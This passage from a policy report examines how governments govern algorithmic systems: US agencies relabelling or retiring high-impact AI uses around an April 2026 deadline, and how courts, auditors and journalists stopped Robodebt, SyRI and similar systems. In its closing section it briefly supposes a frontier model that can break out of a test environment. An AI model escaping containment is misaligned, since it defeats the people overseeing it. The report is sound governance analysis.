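| Systems that only follow fixed rules | Covered | Not covered |
| Who rates the risk | The department, by questionnaire | The agency |
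| Who reviews the system | Experts who did not build it, from level II | A reviewer inside the agency who did not work on it |
| Approval from outside the agency | Ministers, at level IV | None |
| Main ways out | A lower score | Relabelling, pilots and waivers |

Robodebt followed fixed rules, so the American memo would not have covered it, but Canada's directive would have.

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet AI risk management requirements. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done about the deadline and compared their inventories of AI uses (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The FBI hadn't finished impact assessments for its nine high-impact uses, which included facial recognition, according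 to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

| Agency | What it did around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguards for 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Kept one high-impact use and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| State | Retired one pilot, and listed no appeal process for its two other high-impact uses |
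| NASA | Removed uses that fell short, but hadn't finished the independent review of the one it kept |
| Energy | Relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system, and hadn't met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |

The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates when FedScoop published its findings. Homeland Security posted its update in July, and *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (FedScoop, 2026) describes the changes. The department's immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond during their immigration cases. ICE had also retired a tool for screening job applicants'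 CVs after at most six months.

Those withdrawals are the best evidence that M-25-21 changed what agencies use. They cluster around the deadline, and the Hurricane Score was the kind of system the memo targeted. But the department didn't say why it had dropped either tool, and agencies often retire software. About 9% of the uses in the 2025 inventory were already retired, so four out of 94 at Veterans Affairs isn't unusual.

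Other changes look more like ways to avoid the rule. Pilots are exempt if limited in scale and duration. ICE reclassified a licence-plate reader as a pilot, although it had been operating since September 2025, and deleted the information about its safeguards. The border agency reclassified an identity-checking app as not high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted its risk information too. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the agency "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it".

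Agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department hadn't labelled high-impact. This makes sense because a waiver takes more work than deciding that a use isn't high-impact. A waiver requires a written risk assessment, a report to the budget office within 30 days and annual certification. An official who decides that a use isn't high-impact has to write down the reason, send it to the agency's own chief AI officer and publish a summary.

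Agencies took that route for 110 uses in the 2025 inventory. The health department labelled two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact, or less than 1%, while Veterans Affairs labelled 59% of its uses that way (FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'*). The health department had previously classed as safety-impacting a system that extracts information about children whom border officials have separated from their parents. It now says that the system's output isn't a principal basis for any decision.

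In August the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI which helps evaluate job applicants usually isn't a high-impact use. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* still requires safeguards or a waiver for uses that are high-impact. OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the evidence and the logic supplies the real basis for the decision (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, FedScoop, 2026). Dutch officials also reviewed the families their model flagged, but they didn't know why it had flagged them. That shouldn't count as independent review under the American test, but the agency using the tool would decide whether it did.

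Mislabelling can cancel much of the benefit of a strong rule. In the example of 100 deployments, a test that could block failing systems stopped 14 of the 20 unsafe ones. If agencies mislabelled half of the unsafe systems and so didn't test them, the test would stop 7, the same number as a rule that only required agencies to publish the results.

### Who stopped the systems

Courts ended SyRI and Robodebt because they could give orders that ministers had to obey. But a court needs someone to bring a case, and an agency can avoid a ruling by dropping that person's debt. Courts may also let a doubtful system continue. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Rost recounts that Wisconsin's Supreme Court couldn't check the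 tool's secret method but allowed judges to keep using the score if they received written warnings and didn't let it determine the sentence. The court in The Hague faced similar secrecy and stopped SyRI.

Auditors can examine systems without waiting for a victim to sue. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six failed basic requirements. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Small Business Administration hadn't published its required AI inventories from 2021 to 2024 (MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*). The agency published its first in March 2026, and in September its inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Because the law required the agency to publish inventories,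 auditors could check whether it had complied. Auditors usually can't switch off a system themselves, so they depend on ministers or legislators to act on their findings.

The Dutch journalists relied heavily on documents that the government hadn't meant to publish. Published inventories have helped reporters by letting them compare versions. FedScoop could see that Homeland Security had erased its safeguards only because the January version was public. Brookings likewise matched more than 1,000 uses across two years and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the riskier category, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. These comparisons exposed the relabelling, but agencies haven't yet reversed it.

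Publicity works fastest when the people harmed all find out at once. In August 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades for students who couldn't sit exams during the pandemic, and lowered about 39% of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. Students protested, and the government abandoned the grades four days after publishing them. By contrast, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt letters to people individually over several years, and many of them assumed the mistake was their own.

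Procurement officers could act earliest, since they can refuse to buy a system whose supplier won't provide test results. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the deployed federal AI uses for which agencies reported whether contractors were involved. None of the cases here ended because a procurement officer refused to buy or renew a system. The GAO found that four large buyers, including the Defense Department and Homeland Security, weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases (Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*). An official at one agency may therefore buy a product without knowing that it failed at another.

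### How far this evidence carries

These cases provide little evidence about the risks from the most capable models. The harm came from ordinary systems, and mostly from the rules and officials around them. A better debt calculation would have fixed Robodebt, but it wouldn't help anyone control a model that can break out of a test environment. The people affected also could not opt out of dealing with the agencies, which made them easy to ignore. A frontier developer's customers can leave, though they may not be the people it endangers.

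Australia stopped Robodebt about five years after the first legal advice on the scheme, and could then refund the money. Refunds were inadequate for many victims, and a catastrophe might have no remedy at all. Rules for frontier AI therefore have to work before harm occurs, and cases where courts and journalists acted afterwards are poor evidence of whether they will.

Famous scandals are also a biased sample. Researchers know about the Dutch and Australian systems because somebody exposed them. The sample leaves out harmful systems that nobody noticed and those that an official quietly rejected at the planning stage. Researchers can therefore use these cases to study how safeguards fail, but not to estimate how often.

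The behaviour of the institutions probably applies to frontier AI better than the technical details do. Officials ignored warnings when stopping would have been expensive or embarrassing, and American agencies used their discretion over which systems the rules covered. Frontier developers have similar reasons to ignore a warning, and California's law also lets them make the initial judgement about whether an incident is reportable.

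The two kinds of system are also starting to overlap. More than three-quarters of the largest federal agencies told the budget office that in 2025 they had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. A caseworker can now ask a general-purpose model to assess a benefit claim, even if the agency bought it to summarise documents. A compute threshold might bring the model's developer under a safety law, but the claimant would still depend on the agency to notice that caseworkers were using the chatbot to help decide claims.
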